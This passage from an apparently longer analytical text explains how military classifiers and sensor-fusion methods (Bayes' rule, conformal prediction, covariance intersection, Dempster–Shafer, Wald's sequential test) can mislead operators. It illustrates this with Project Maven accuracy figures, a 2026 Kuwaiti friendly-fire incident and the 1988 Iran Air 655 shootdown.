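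Camouflage and bad weather mainly reduce the share of real targets that a classifier catches. If snow cuts that share from 95% to 50% in the ship example and the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the chance that a flagged contact is hostile falls from 33% to about 21%. The chance that an unflagged contact is hostile rises from 0.3% to 2.8%. This tenfold increase is the more dangerous change because no alert prompts staff to look again.

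Decoys work the other way, by causing the software to flag harmless objects. Suppose an enemy sets out so many that half of the harmless objects are decoys, and the software flags 95% of them. The false-alarm rate across all harmless objects rises to 52.5%, and the chance that a flagged object is a real threat falls to about 9%.

Objects unlike anything in the training data are harder to allow for, since nobody has measured how the classifier responds to them. A program with a fixed list of labels must still assign one, sometimes with a high score. According to the same review, early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. Analysts can easily dismiss a flying school bus, but somebody may act on a rock labelled as a building because that label is plausible.

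### What the published figures for Maven measure

The accuracy figure people quote most often for Maven is about 60%. It comes from Manson's February 2024 article for Bloomberg, which reported that the software recognised tanks correctly about 60% of the time, while soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a brief dated 29 February, repeats the article's opening account of a 2020 exercise, in which soldiers confirmed the program's choice of an old tank before it alerted a rocket launcher. The 60% figure covers only one kind of target, and it is out of date because the developers have since changed the software.

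Earlier figures for Maven's accuracy seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia. These figures could both be true if "80% accuracy" means that the software found 80% of the objects present, because most of its detections could still be false. The ship's classifier, for example, catches 95% of attackers, but two thirds of its flags are wrong. Without the whole confusion matrix, nobody can tell which kind of accuracy a figure describes.

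Manson's book also has figures from the war in Ukraine. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, long after the Americans began using it there. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area held 20 real targets and the software found every one, about 2% of its detections would be right. Analysts would have to discard the other 98% before they could use the list, and the time this takes must be subtracted from the time the software saves.

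The book also records successes. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team ran the software on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. During a raid, according to Kraus, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. These two cases show that the software can catch what people overlook, but they don't show how often it does so or how many false detections came with them.

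*MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026), from the Modern War Institute at West Point, concludes that algorithms can surpass people in how much they identify, "but not necessarily in accuracy". Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A rise in deaths alone can't show that classification got worse, because deaths can also rise when faster targeting leads to more strikes. But the burden of proof is on those who claim an improvement, and scattered percentages without a shared definition are not enough.

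### Letting the software answer "unknown"

A classifier that may decline to answer makes fewer mistakes on the contacts it does label. Suppose the ship's software keeps "hostile" and "not hostile" for clear cases and marks the rest "unknown":

| | "Hostile" | "Unknown" | "Not hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hostile aircraft | 400 | 90 | 10 |
| 9,500 other aircraft | 95 | 1,405 | 8,000 |
| Share that is hostile | 81% | 6% | 0.1% |

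An aircraft labelled "hostile" is now an attacker four times in five, up from one time in three. But 1,495 aircraft are now labelled "unknown", and somebody must examine them by other means. Each has a 6% chance of being an attacker, compared with 5% before classification, so the "unknown" label is almost no evidence either way, as it should be.

The designers still have to decide when to label something "unknown". One way is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s. It gives every label that the evidence cannot rule out, instead of a single best guess.

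Staff begin with, say, 99 contacts of known identity that the developers did not use in training. They record the score that the classifier gave to each contact's correct label and sort these scores from lowest to highest. If they want the output to include the right label at least 95% of the time, they take the fifth-lowest score as the cut-off, and the software lists every label that scores at least that much. Suppose the cut-off is 0.20. If a new aircraft scores 0.55 for fighter, 0.35 for airliner and 0.10 for helicopter, the software reports "fighter or airliner", which leaves its identity unknown to a captain deciding whether to fire. If the scores are 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02, the software reports only "fighter".

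The guarantee holds if the new aircraft is the same sort of case as the 99 test contacts. The score of its correct label is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among theirs, and only five of those positions are below the cut-off. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores or a good classifier, but a poor classifier produces longer lists of possible labels.

The weak point is the assumption that the new aircraft is the same sort of case as the test contacts. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new contacts together would not change the probabilities. The assumption fails in snow if staff collected the test contacts in summer. It also fails if an enemy pilot studies the classifier and flies like an airliner, because he chose that behaviour in response to the classifier. If the aircraft's type is missing from the list of labels,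 no selection from that list can contain the right answer.

The 95% is also an average over all contacts. When 95% of aircraft are harmless, software that labelled every aircraft "not hostile" would meet the target but miss every attacker. Staff can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each class, but a 95% guarantee then requires at least 19 examples of each class, and a 99% guarantee at least 99. Few forces have 99 recordings of real attackers in present conditions.

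Even with separate cut-offs, a lone "hostile" label isn't 95% reliable. The cut-offs allow errors on 5% of the 9,500 harmless aircraft, so 475 of them could be labelled only "hostile", nearly as many as the 500 attackers. The captain still has to use Bayes' rule to work out how likely an aircraft with that label is to be an attacker.

### When "not identified as friendly" becomes "hostile"

Some rules have no "unknown" category and treat as hostile every aircraft that has not been identified as friendly. Such a rule would add the 1,495 unknowns in the table above to the 495 aircraft labelled hostile. Of these 1,990 aircraft, 1,500 would be harmless.

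When the rule is used with IFF, its results depend on whether the ship's equipment is working properly. With working equipment, it would class 495 attackers and 190 harmless aircraft as hostile out of 10,000 contacts. With the fault that loses 40% of replies from harmless aircraft, it would class 3,800 harmless aircraft as hostile without catching any more attackers. Waiting for proof may let an attacker through, as defenders of such rules can point out. That risk affects how high the chance of an attack must be before a crew fires, but the crew can decide that without classing an unidentified aircraft as a confirmed enemy.

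On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistook three American F-15E Strike Eagles for enemy aircraft and shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed the main facts that day in a press release, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It said that all six crew members had ejected safely, that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, and that the cause was under investigation. It didn't identify the weapon or explain the mistake.

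General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said the losses were "not from hostile enemy fire", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Three US F-15Es Shot Down by Kuwaiti Friendly Fire; Crews Safe*. The same article quotes Kuwait's defence ministry as saying that its forces had "confronted a number of hostile aerial targets" around dawn.

All the more specific details come from anonymous sources. Three people familiar with the investigation's first findings told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three aircraft with three missiles. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not verify this. The Hungarian news site Infostart, citing The War Zone, adds that Kuwaiti fighters were in the air to stop the incoming drones.

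The reason for the mistake is less certain still. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026), which also relays the Journal's account, says that the pilot may have misidentified the jets and that investigators were also examining ground-based systems. It mentions an IFF fault or a breakdown in communication with ground control only as speculation. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, a third-hand version of the Journal's account, reports that Kuwaiti forces were on maximum alert and declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. None of these accounts attributes the mistake to decision-support software. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, a tally with entries as late as September 2026, still cites Central Command's original report for the three losses.

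If the Kuwaiti forces did declare the jets hostile on sight, they may have used the wrong base rate. In an invented example, there are 100 objects in the sky that morning, of which 80 are attacking drones and 20 are fighters, and one of the fighters is hostile. Across all 100 objects, 81% are hostile, and a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9.5 raises the chance that an object is hostile to 98%. Among the fighters, only 5% are hostile, and the same flag raises the chance to one in three. A real crew could count fighters separately from drones, because a jet fighter flies several times faster than a propeller-driven attack drone and radar measures speed directly.

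## Combining reports that disagree

When the ship's classifier flags the approaching aircraft, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is still only one in three. A second report can help only if it describes the same aircraft and adds information the first did not contain. Fusion software first converts the reports to a common time reference and coordinate system, then assigns each to a track, combines them, and tests whether they are compatible.

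### Putting reports on one clock and one map

After the software has adjusted two reports to the same moment, it can compare the ship's measurement with the patrol plane's only if it has data on where each antenna was and which way it pointed. A one-degree error in the patrol plane's heading shifts an aircraft 60 km from the plane by about a kilometre on the ship's map.

Engineers call such an error a bias. It pushes every report from that radar the same way, so averaging a hundred reports doesn't remove it. Averaging the differences between two radars' reports helps reveal it. Suppose the positions the two radars report for the same aircraft usually differ by about 500 metres at random. A constant offset of 300 metres would be undetectable in any single comparison. Over 100 independent comparisons, the random part of the average shrinks to about 50 metres, which makes the offset detectable.

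The pattern of the differences suggests the cause. A misaligned antenna produces a sideways error that grows with distance, whereas a wrong clock shifts the aircraft's reported position along its course. The crew can't tell from two sensors alone which is at fault, but it can check both against an aircraft whose position it knows, such as the ship's own helicopter, or bring in a third sensor. Even a noisier third sensor can help detect faults, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* points out. Software can also treat the bias as one more unknown and estimate it together with the aircraft's position, which the textbook calls state augmentation.

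### Deciding which track a report belongs to

Data association starts with the search region around each track's predicted position. If the software measures position in two coordinates and extends the region to about three times the typical error, a genuine echo falls inside it 99% of the time. In crowded airspace, one echo can fall inside several regions.

An echo may belong to a track other than the nearest one, because some tracks are harder to predict than others. Suppose an echo falls 400 metres from the predicted position of aircraft A and 600 metres from that of aircraft B. Predictions for A, which has been flying straight, are typically off by 100 metres, while those for B, which has been turning, are typically off by 300 metres. The echo's distance from the predicted position is four times the typical error for A but only twice the typical error for B, so the echo more probably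 came from B.

Matching echoes one at a time can also go wrong. Suppose echo 1 is 1 typical error from A and 1.5 from B, and echo 2 is 2 from A and 5 from B. Software that takes the best match first gives echo 1 to A and leaves B with echo 2, which is a very poor fit. Giving echo 2 to A and echo 1 to B makes both matches plausible. Better trackers compare whole assignments, usually by adding up the squared distances (26 for the first assignment and 6.25 for the second). Some trackers keep several assignments open until later echoes show which is most likely, which takes more computing time. Others update each track with a weighted mixture of the nearby echoes, which can pull the tracks of two close aircraft together.

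Labels and IFF replies need the same care as positions. A reply reaches the ship as a separate radio signal, and the equipment has to work out from its direction and delay which aircraft sent it. Attributing a reply to the wrong aircraft can make it much weaker evidence. Suppose half of all hostile fighters would answer with a certain military code, and a harmless aircraft would appear to do so in only one query out of 1,000. The code then has a likelihood ratio of 500 and raises the chance that the aircraft is an attacker from 5% to 96%. If the equipment is listening near a busy military airfield and picks up a stray code in one query out of ten, the ratio drops to 5 and the code raises the chance to only 21%.

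### Combining positions and testing the result

Once two reports belong to the same track, the standard method averages them, weighting each by the inverse of its squared typical error. If the ship's radar puts the aircraft at 50.0 km with a typical error of 100 metres, and a partner's radar puts it at 50.3 km with a typical error of 200 metres, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined distance is 50.06 km, with a typical error of 89 metres.

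If the partner's radar instead puts the aircraft at 51.0 km, the same formula gives 50.2 km, still with an error of 89 metres. That error depends only on the sensors' stated errors, not on how far apart their reports are, so the software needs a separate test for disagreement. If both stated errors are right, the gap between the two reports should typically be about 224 metres (the square root of 100² + 200²). A gap of 300 metres is therefore unremarkable, but the 1,000-metre gap here is about 4.5 times the typical gap and would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

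When the test fails, the software should not merge the reports until it or the crew has looked for a cause. The reports may describe two aircraft, a clock or antenna may be off, or one sensor may be less accurate than assumed. A single mild failure is weak evidence of any of these, because the test also rejects a small share of genuine matches, such as 1%. Repeated failures involving the same sensor are a reason to check it.

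### Second opinions and copies

The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. If a second classifier with the same likelihood ratio of 9.5 also flags the aircraft, and its errors are independent of the first's, the combined ratio is 9.5 × 9.5, or about 90. The chance that the aircraft is hostile then rises from 5% to about 83%.

If the second flag is only the first one relayed through another ship, the chance that the aircraft is an attacker stays at 33%. Many second flags are partly independent of the first. For example, two classifiers trained on the same images may make the same mistakes. Suppose that, among aircraft the first classifier has already flagged, the second flags 97% of the attackers and 60% of the harmless ones.

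| Source of the second flag | Likelihood ratio it adds | Chance that the aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Independent classifier | 9.5 | 83% |
| Classifier with similar weaknesses | 1.6 | 45% |
| Relay of the first flag | 1 | 33% |

All three second flags can look identical on the captain's screen. Testers can measure the case in the middle row by running both classifiers on the same known contacts and counting how often both get the same contact wrong. Separate accuracy figures don't show this.

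Copies also make positions look more accurate than they are. Suppose a ship sends its track to a partner, receives it back, and fuses it with its own track as if it were new. The returned track adds no information, but the software halves its estimate of the squared error. After ten such rounds, it reports a typical error of 100 metres as about 3 metres. It then searches too small a region around the predicted position and may reject genuine echoes.

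The best protection is to label each report with the sensor that made the observation and the time it was made, and to keep that label through every relay. Networks can also make one unit responsible for reporting each track, so that others don't send duplicates. Neither method reveals what two different sensors have in common, such as a faulty map.

### Covariance intersection

Sometimes nobody knows how much two reports have in common. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed a cautious method for this case, called covariance intersection, in the 1990s. For a single coordinate it computes

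1/*σ*² = *ω*/*σ*_A² + (1 − *ω*)/*σ*_B²,

where *σ*_A and *σ*_B are the two sources' stated errors, *σ* is the error of the combined estimate, and *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1. The combined position uses the same weights. Ordinary fusion would count both terms in full. Here the weights add up to one, so two copies of a report count as one.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates this with two estimates that each have a squared error, or variance, of 1. Fusing them as independent gives a variance of 1/2, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. The variance of 1 is correct if the estimates are copies, but if they are independent, covariance intersection gives up a real improvement and reports a standard deviation about 41% larger than necessary.

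For a single coordinate, covariance intersection can't produce a smaller error estimate than the better source does. It helps more when the sources are accurate in different directions. Suppose the ship's radar is accurate to 50 metres north to south and 500 metres east to west, while the patrol plane, viewing from the side, is accurate to 500 metres north to south and 50 metres east to west. Fusion that assumes the sources' errors are independent gives an error of about 50 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives about 70 metres in both, still far less than the 500-metre error each source has in its weaker direction.

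*State Estimation* (2026) notes that the method's guarantee holds for any weight between 0 and 1. Whatever the two sources have in common, the combined estimate will not overstate its accuracy. This holds only if neither source's reported error is too low, so the method can't protect against a misaligned radar that is reported as accurate. The combined estimate is also pessimistic, because the method treats all the data as fully correlated and can't use any independent information.

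*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) compares covariance intersection with a method designed for the worst possible correlation, and finds covariance intersection's error bound "very conservative" in one example. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) argues that covariance intersection is the optimal conservative choice for combining unbiased estimates that each cover part of a target's state. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) examines a variant that recovers some precision when engineers know that part of each error is independent. Measuring the dependence between errors, where possible, is better than guarding against every possible correlation.

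A similar rule for labels would raise the two likelihood ratios to powers that add up to one before multiplying them. For two flags that each have a ratio of 9.5, the result is 9.5, and the chance of an attack stays at 33%. But caution is less straightforward for labels than for positions, because underestimating the chance of an attack may lead the captain to ignore a real attacker, while a search region that is too large still contains the aircraft.

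### Dempster–Shafer combination and Zadeh's example

Bayes' rule needs a probability for every possibility, even when a source can't distinguish between some of them. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed an alternative in the 1960s and 1970s that allows part of the belief to stay uncommitted. Each source's report distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities. A radar report might assign 0.6 to "fighter" and 0.4 to "any aircraft". If a camera image shows only that the aircraft is small, its report might assign 0.5 to "fighter or helicopter" and 0.5 to "any aircraft".

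Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to what the two sets have in common. Here "fighter" receives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.6. "Fighter or helicopter" receives 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 stays on "any aircraft". The camera's report narrows the possibilities without adding to the mass on "fighter".

If two sets have nothing in common, their product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining masses until they total 1. In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh constructed a case in which this gives a strange answer. His example involved two doctors and a patient, but it works equally well with aircraft:

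| | Fighter | Airliner | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Source B | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A helicopter is the only possibility that both sources allow. Multiplying their values for it gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 is conflict. After scaling, the rule assigns complete certainty to a helicopter, even though it was very unlikely according to each source.

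Defenders of the rule reply that the answer follows from the inputs. Source A completely rules out an airliner and source B a fighter, so if both are fully reliable, only a helicopter is left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer given the same zeros. If each source instead assigns 0.98 to its leading candidate and 0.01 to each alternative, the result is about 50% fighter, 50% airliner and 0.5% helicopter. The defenders therefore locate the mistake in entering zeros for aircraft types that nobody had actually ruled out.

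Shafer himself proposed discounting sources that may be unreliable. If each source has a 10% chance of being worthless, the software multiplies its masses by 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 on "any aircraft". The combined result is then 47% fighter, 47% airliner, 1% helicopter and 5% "any aircraft". Ronald Yager proposed moving the conflict to "any aircraft" instead of discarding it, which in this case puts almost all the mass there. Philippe Smets preferred to keep the conflict as a separate quantity, as a sign that a source is wrong or that the true answer isn't on the list.

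These replies answer Zadeh's example, but each requires a judgment about how far to trust the sources. For a crew, the discarded conflict of 0.9999 is more useful than the final label because it shows that something has gone wrong. But two sources that both put 0.5 on "fighter" and 0.5 on "airliner" also produce a conflict of 0.5, even though they agree entirely. Dempster's rule also assumes that sources are independent, so if the software receives the radar's 0.6 for "fighter" twice, the mass on "fighter" rises to 0.84.

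### When to show the disagreement

Averaging reports makes sense when they differ by no more than their stated errors. It is misleading when the average describes something neither source observed. For example, if one sensor reports a climb of 10 metres per second and another reports a descent at the same rate, the average is level flight.

The software should then show both reports, with the source and age of each, and say whether they come from separate sensors. It should do this only when the disagreement fails the consistency test and the two versions would lead to different actions. For example, a captain would treat an aircraft climbing away towards its cruising height very differently from one diving at the ship. A crew that sees a hundred trivial conflicts an hour will start to ignore them.

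### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team didn't have the airliner's flight recorders, but it had recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which showed second by second what the ship's sensors had tracked and which buttons many of the operators had pressed. The United States was investigating its own conduct, but testimony from another warship, the frigate USS Sides, supported the key recorded data.

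The Airbus took off at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. It headed for Dubai along a civil air route 20 nautical miles (37 km) wide. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. Its radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 km) away. The force's standing instructions were to label any track that started in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an operator gave the airliner that label.

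From take-off until the missiles hit, the airliner's transponder sent code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. The recordings contain no other IFF code for it. But at about 06:50, the officer responsible for identification reported code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters. Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped for Mode II.

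The inquiry attributed the reading to a data association error. The officer was using a separate IFF display and kept the airliner's symbol selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the region from which his equipment accepted replies stayed near Bandar Abbas. At 300 knots, an aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles in 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at the airport could have sent the code.

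The main Aegis system attached IFF replies to tracks automatically. The officer's display could also show replies that the system had not matched to any track, and he made the match himself. He announced a possible F-14 to the crew, and another operator added an F-14 tag to the airliner's symbol on the large screen. A colleague queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply, which conflicted with the first reading, but the F-14 tag stayed.

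The Vincennes first reported the airliner over the ships' data link as track 4474, and the Sides reported it as 4131. Aegis correctly merged the two tracks under 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, asked about the airliner using its old track number, 4474. His crew replied that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the aircraft that then had that number. The recordings partly support this account. They show that an operator selected 4474 for five seconds, and that track 4474 was moving at 448 knots and the airliner at about 380. The ship's later message to its superiors gave the supposed fighter's speed as 445 knots.

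The inquiry concluded that no track crossover had occurred on the data link, because two aircraft never carried the number 4131 at once. Someone could still have asked for the wrong number. The recordings can't settle this, because investigators could not extract the actions at the captain's own console. But the old number, 4474, had disappeared from the system by about the time the most important reports of a descent began, so it can't easily explain all of them.

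**The recorded climb and the reported descent.** The airliner climbed throughout its flight. Several members of the crew remembered something else:

| Distance from the Vincennes (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | One crew member's later recollection (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the air picture current for the other officers, then began to report a descent. The inquiry suggested that he may have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused distance with altitude on his screen. The distance was falling steadily as the aircraft approached. Medical experts who advised the inquiry also proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which someone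 under stress distorts new information to fit what he already believes. One man's memory of an altitude of 7,800 feet apparently came from the airliner's fall after the missiles hit it.

Three others supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, wrote in his endorsement of the report that it wasn't clear they had reached this conclusion independently. If a report of a descent had a likelihood ratio of 5, four independent reports would multiply the odds of an attack by 625, but four people repeating one voice on the same circuit would multiply them by only 5. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have checked the altitude on his console but did not. The large screens Rogers used could not show live altitude.

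Operators on the frigate Sides, 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes, read a Mode III code, saw the aircraft climbing and independently judged it to be a commercial flight. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, also decided that it was no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own and did not pass on his assessment. On the Vincennes, one officer told Rogers that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. He held fire at 20 nautical miles, the distance at which he had said he would engage. At 06:54:05 he turned the firing key, and 38 seconds later the first missile hit the airliner, which was at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

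### Did the crew reject a correct identification?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Citing a 2024 work by Kahn and others, they write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The inquiry's evidence doesn't support this claim. Aegis recorded the right position, altitude and IFF code, but it did not display the aircraft as an airliner. An operator had entered the identification label "unknown assumed enemy", and the crew later added the F-14 tag. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

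Code 6760 did not identify the aircraft either, since military aircraft can also send Mode III codes. The climb was stronger evidence against an attack, though not proof. The crew failed to use correct sensor data, which is different from receiving a machine's advice and overruling it. Several of them seem not to have realised that the data contradicted what they were hearing.

The design of the equipment was also partly at fault. Before the report came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* cited Pentagon sources who said that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, but it recommended changing the design. It asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF listening region follow the selected track and to consider showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.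 The existing design left the crew to match the IFF reply by hand and to work out from changing numbers whether the aircraft was climbing, all during a gun battle.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis system. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought this report was probably not decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would still have been an assumed enemy that ignored warnings and kept approaching, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, combining the reports better would not have been enough to save the airliner, because any unidentified aircraft from Iran was already labeled a threat by default.

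## Deciding whether to act, wait or look again

A captain who treats every unidentified aircraft as a possible enemy still has to decide how high the chance of an attack must be before the ship fires. The captain estimates that chance, *p*, from the evidence. The threshold for firing depends on how much harm would result from shooting at a harmless aircraft and from failing to shoot at an attacker.

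### The firing threshold

Let *M* be the loss if an attack goes unstopped, *F* the loss from hitting a harmless aircraft, and *s* the chance that firing stops a real attack. If the captain fires, the ship may fail to stop an attacker or may destroy a harmless aircraft. If the captain holds fire, only a real attack causes a loss:

expected loss from firing = *p*(1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*F*

expected loss from holding = *pM*.

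Firing is better when its expected loss is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to

*p* · *s* · *M* > (1 − *p*) · *F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *sM*).

After the first hostile flag, the aircraft approaching the ship has a one-in-three chance of being an attacker. If shooting down a harmless aircraft is three times as bad as suffering an attack (*F* = 3, *M* = 1) and *s* is 0.9, firing has an expected loss of 2.03 and holding has an expected loss of 0.33. The captain should hold until the chance of an attack passes 3/3.9, or 77%.

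No sensor can measure *F* or *M*. If *F* were 0.3, the threshold would drop to 25% and the same flag would justify firing. Two systems with identical radars and classifiers could give opposite advice if they used different values for *F* or *M*. Any software that recommends "engage" has a ratio of *F* to *M* built into it, even if its designers never wrote it down, and the officers accountable for the shot should know what it is.

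### What one more look is worth

Suppose a second sensor, whose errors are independent of the first's, can examine the aircraft within 60 seconds. It reports 95% of attackers as hostile, along with 5% of harmless aircraft. The delay leaves less time for another missile if the first one misses, so *s* falls to 0.8. If the captain waits and fires only on a second hostile report, the expected loss is

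⅓ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) × 1 + ⅔ × 0.05 × 3 = 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18.

The 0.08 covers attackers that the sensor misses or the later shot fails to stop, and the 0.10 covers harmless aircraft that it wrongly reports. Waiting roughly halves the loss from holding, and it is far better than firing at once. But this depends on the figures:

| Change to the example | Fire now | Hold | Wait, fire if the second report is hostile |
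|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Later shot works only 30% of the time | 2.03 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Second sensor flags 20% of harmless aircraft | 2.03 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Unstopped attack ten times as costly | 2.33 | 3.33 | 0.90 |
| Same, and later shot works 30% of the time | 2.33 | 3.33 | 2.48 |
| Chance of an attack already 97% | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

In the second and third rows, the captain's best choice is to hold fire regardless of what the second sensor reports. In the last two, the best choice is to fire at once, because waiting for the extra report would do more harm than good.

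With the original losses and sensor, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is between about 16% and 95%. Below 16%, even a second hostile report would not raise the chance to the 79% threshold for the later shot. For an ordinary contact, one hostile report would raise the chance of its being hostile from 5% to only 50%.

If the captain mistakes a relay of the first flag for an independent report and fires, the expected loss is 2.07. This is worse than firing straight away, because the captain has waited a minute and learned nothing.

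### Looking until the evidence is strong enough

A crew usually receives a stream of reports and has to decide after each one whether to keep looking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this in the 1940s, while studying how to inspect munitions without testing more than necessary. His sequential probability ratio test multiplies the likelihood ratios of the reports as they arrive. The tester stops when the product rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one, and otherwise takes another reading.

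The limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept. For at most about 1% false alarms and 5% missed detections, Wald's approximations put the upper limit at 0.95/0.01, or 95, and the lower limit at 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. Suppose the crew gets a new reading of the aircraft's behaviour every ten seconds, and that attackers look threatening in 70% of readings and harmless aircraft in 30%. Each threatening reading multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each other reading multiplies them by 3/7. The product of these factors passes 95 once threatening readings outnumber the others by six, and falls below 0.05 once the others outnumber them by four.

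On average this takes about 14 readings for an attacker and 10 for a harmless aircraft. A test that always took the same number of readings would need more than 25 to make as few mistakes. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average. The proof assumes independent readings, but radar readings often aren't independent, and ten readings of an aircraft flying straight give little more information than one.

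Wald's test also has no time limit, whereas the captain has 180 seconds, enough for 18 readings. By then, the test would still be undecided in about one attack in five. The usual remedy is to work backwards from the deadline. At the deadline, only the firing threshold matters (79% if *s* is 0.8). With one good look left, as in the earlier example, the captain should fire at once only above 95%. The range in which it is worth looking again therefore narrows to the threshold as the deadline approaches.

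Running out of time does not lower the threshold for shooting. If an aircraft has a one-in-three chance of being hostile, it is still well short of the threshold, so the captain should hold fire. Delay can even raise the threshold, because a late shot prevents less harm. If *s* drops to 0.3, the chance of an attack has to reach 91% to justify shooting. People under pressure, however, tend to feel that running out of time is itself a reason to shoot.

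### Steps a crew can take back

Operators can take less drastic actions than firing, such as making a radio call. A mistaken call does almost no harm, so even a small chance of an attack justifies one.

A **query or warning** can produce evidence and gives an innocent pilot a chance to turn away. If 40% of harmless aircraft answer convincingly and only 5% of attackers do, a convincing answer lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 33% to 6%. Silence raises it only to 44%, because an airline crew may be listening on another frequency or may not realise the ship is addressing them.

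**Manoeuvring** gains little time. A ship fleeing at 15 metres per second from an aircraft flying at 250 delays its approach to within 15 km by about 11 seconds. Turning to see whether the aircraft follows is also a weak test at long range. After a minute the ship has moved 900 metres sideways, and an attacker 45 km away needs to change course by only about one degree to keep pointing at it. A turn may still help by bringing more weapons to bear.

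Raising readiness reduces the expected loss from waiting. If a crew with its missiles prepared can still stop 88% of attacks after the 60-second delay, that loss falls from 0.18 to 0.15. A fighter can identify the contact by sight, but only if it is already close by.

An opponent may see some of these steps and respond to them. Aiming a fire-control radar at a military aircraft is reversible for the ship, but the pilot may take it for the start of an attack.

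### What the law requires in case of doubt

A large enough *M* can make the formula's threshold very low. With *F* at 3, *s* at 0.9 and *M* at 30, an officer using the formula to defend a crowded ship would fire at a 10% chance of an attack. The law of armed conflict does not allow the decision to rest on that calculation alone. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

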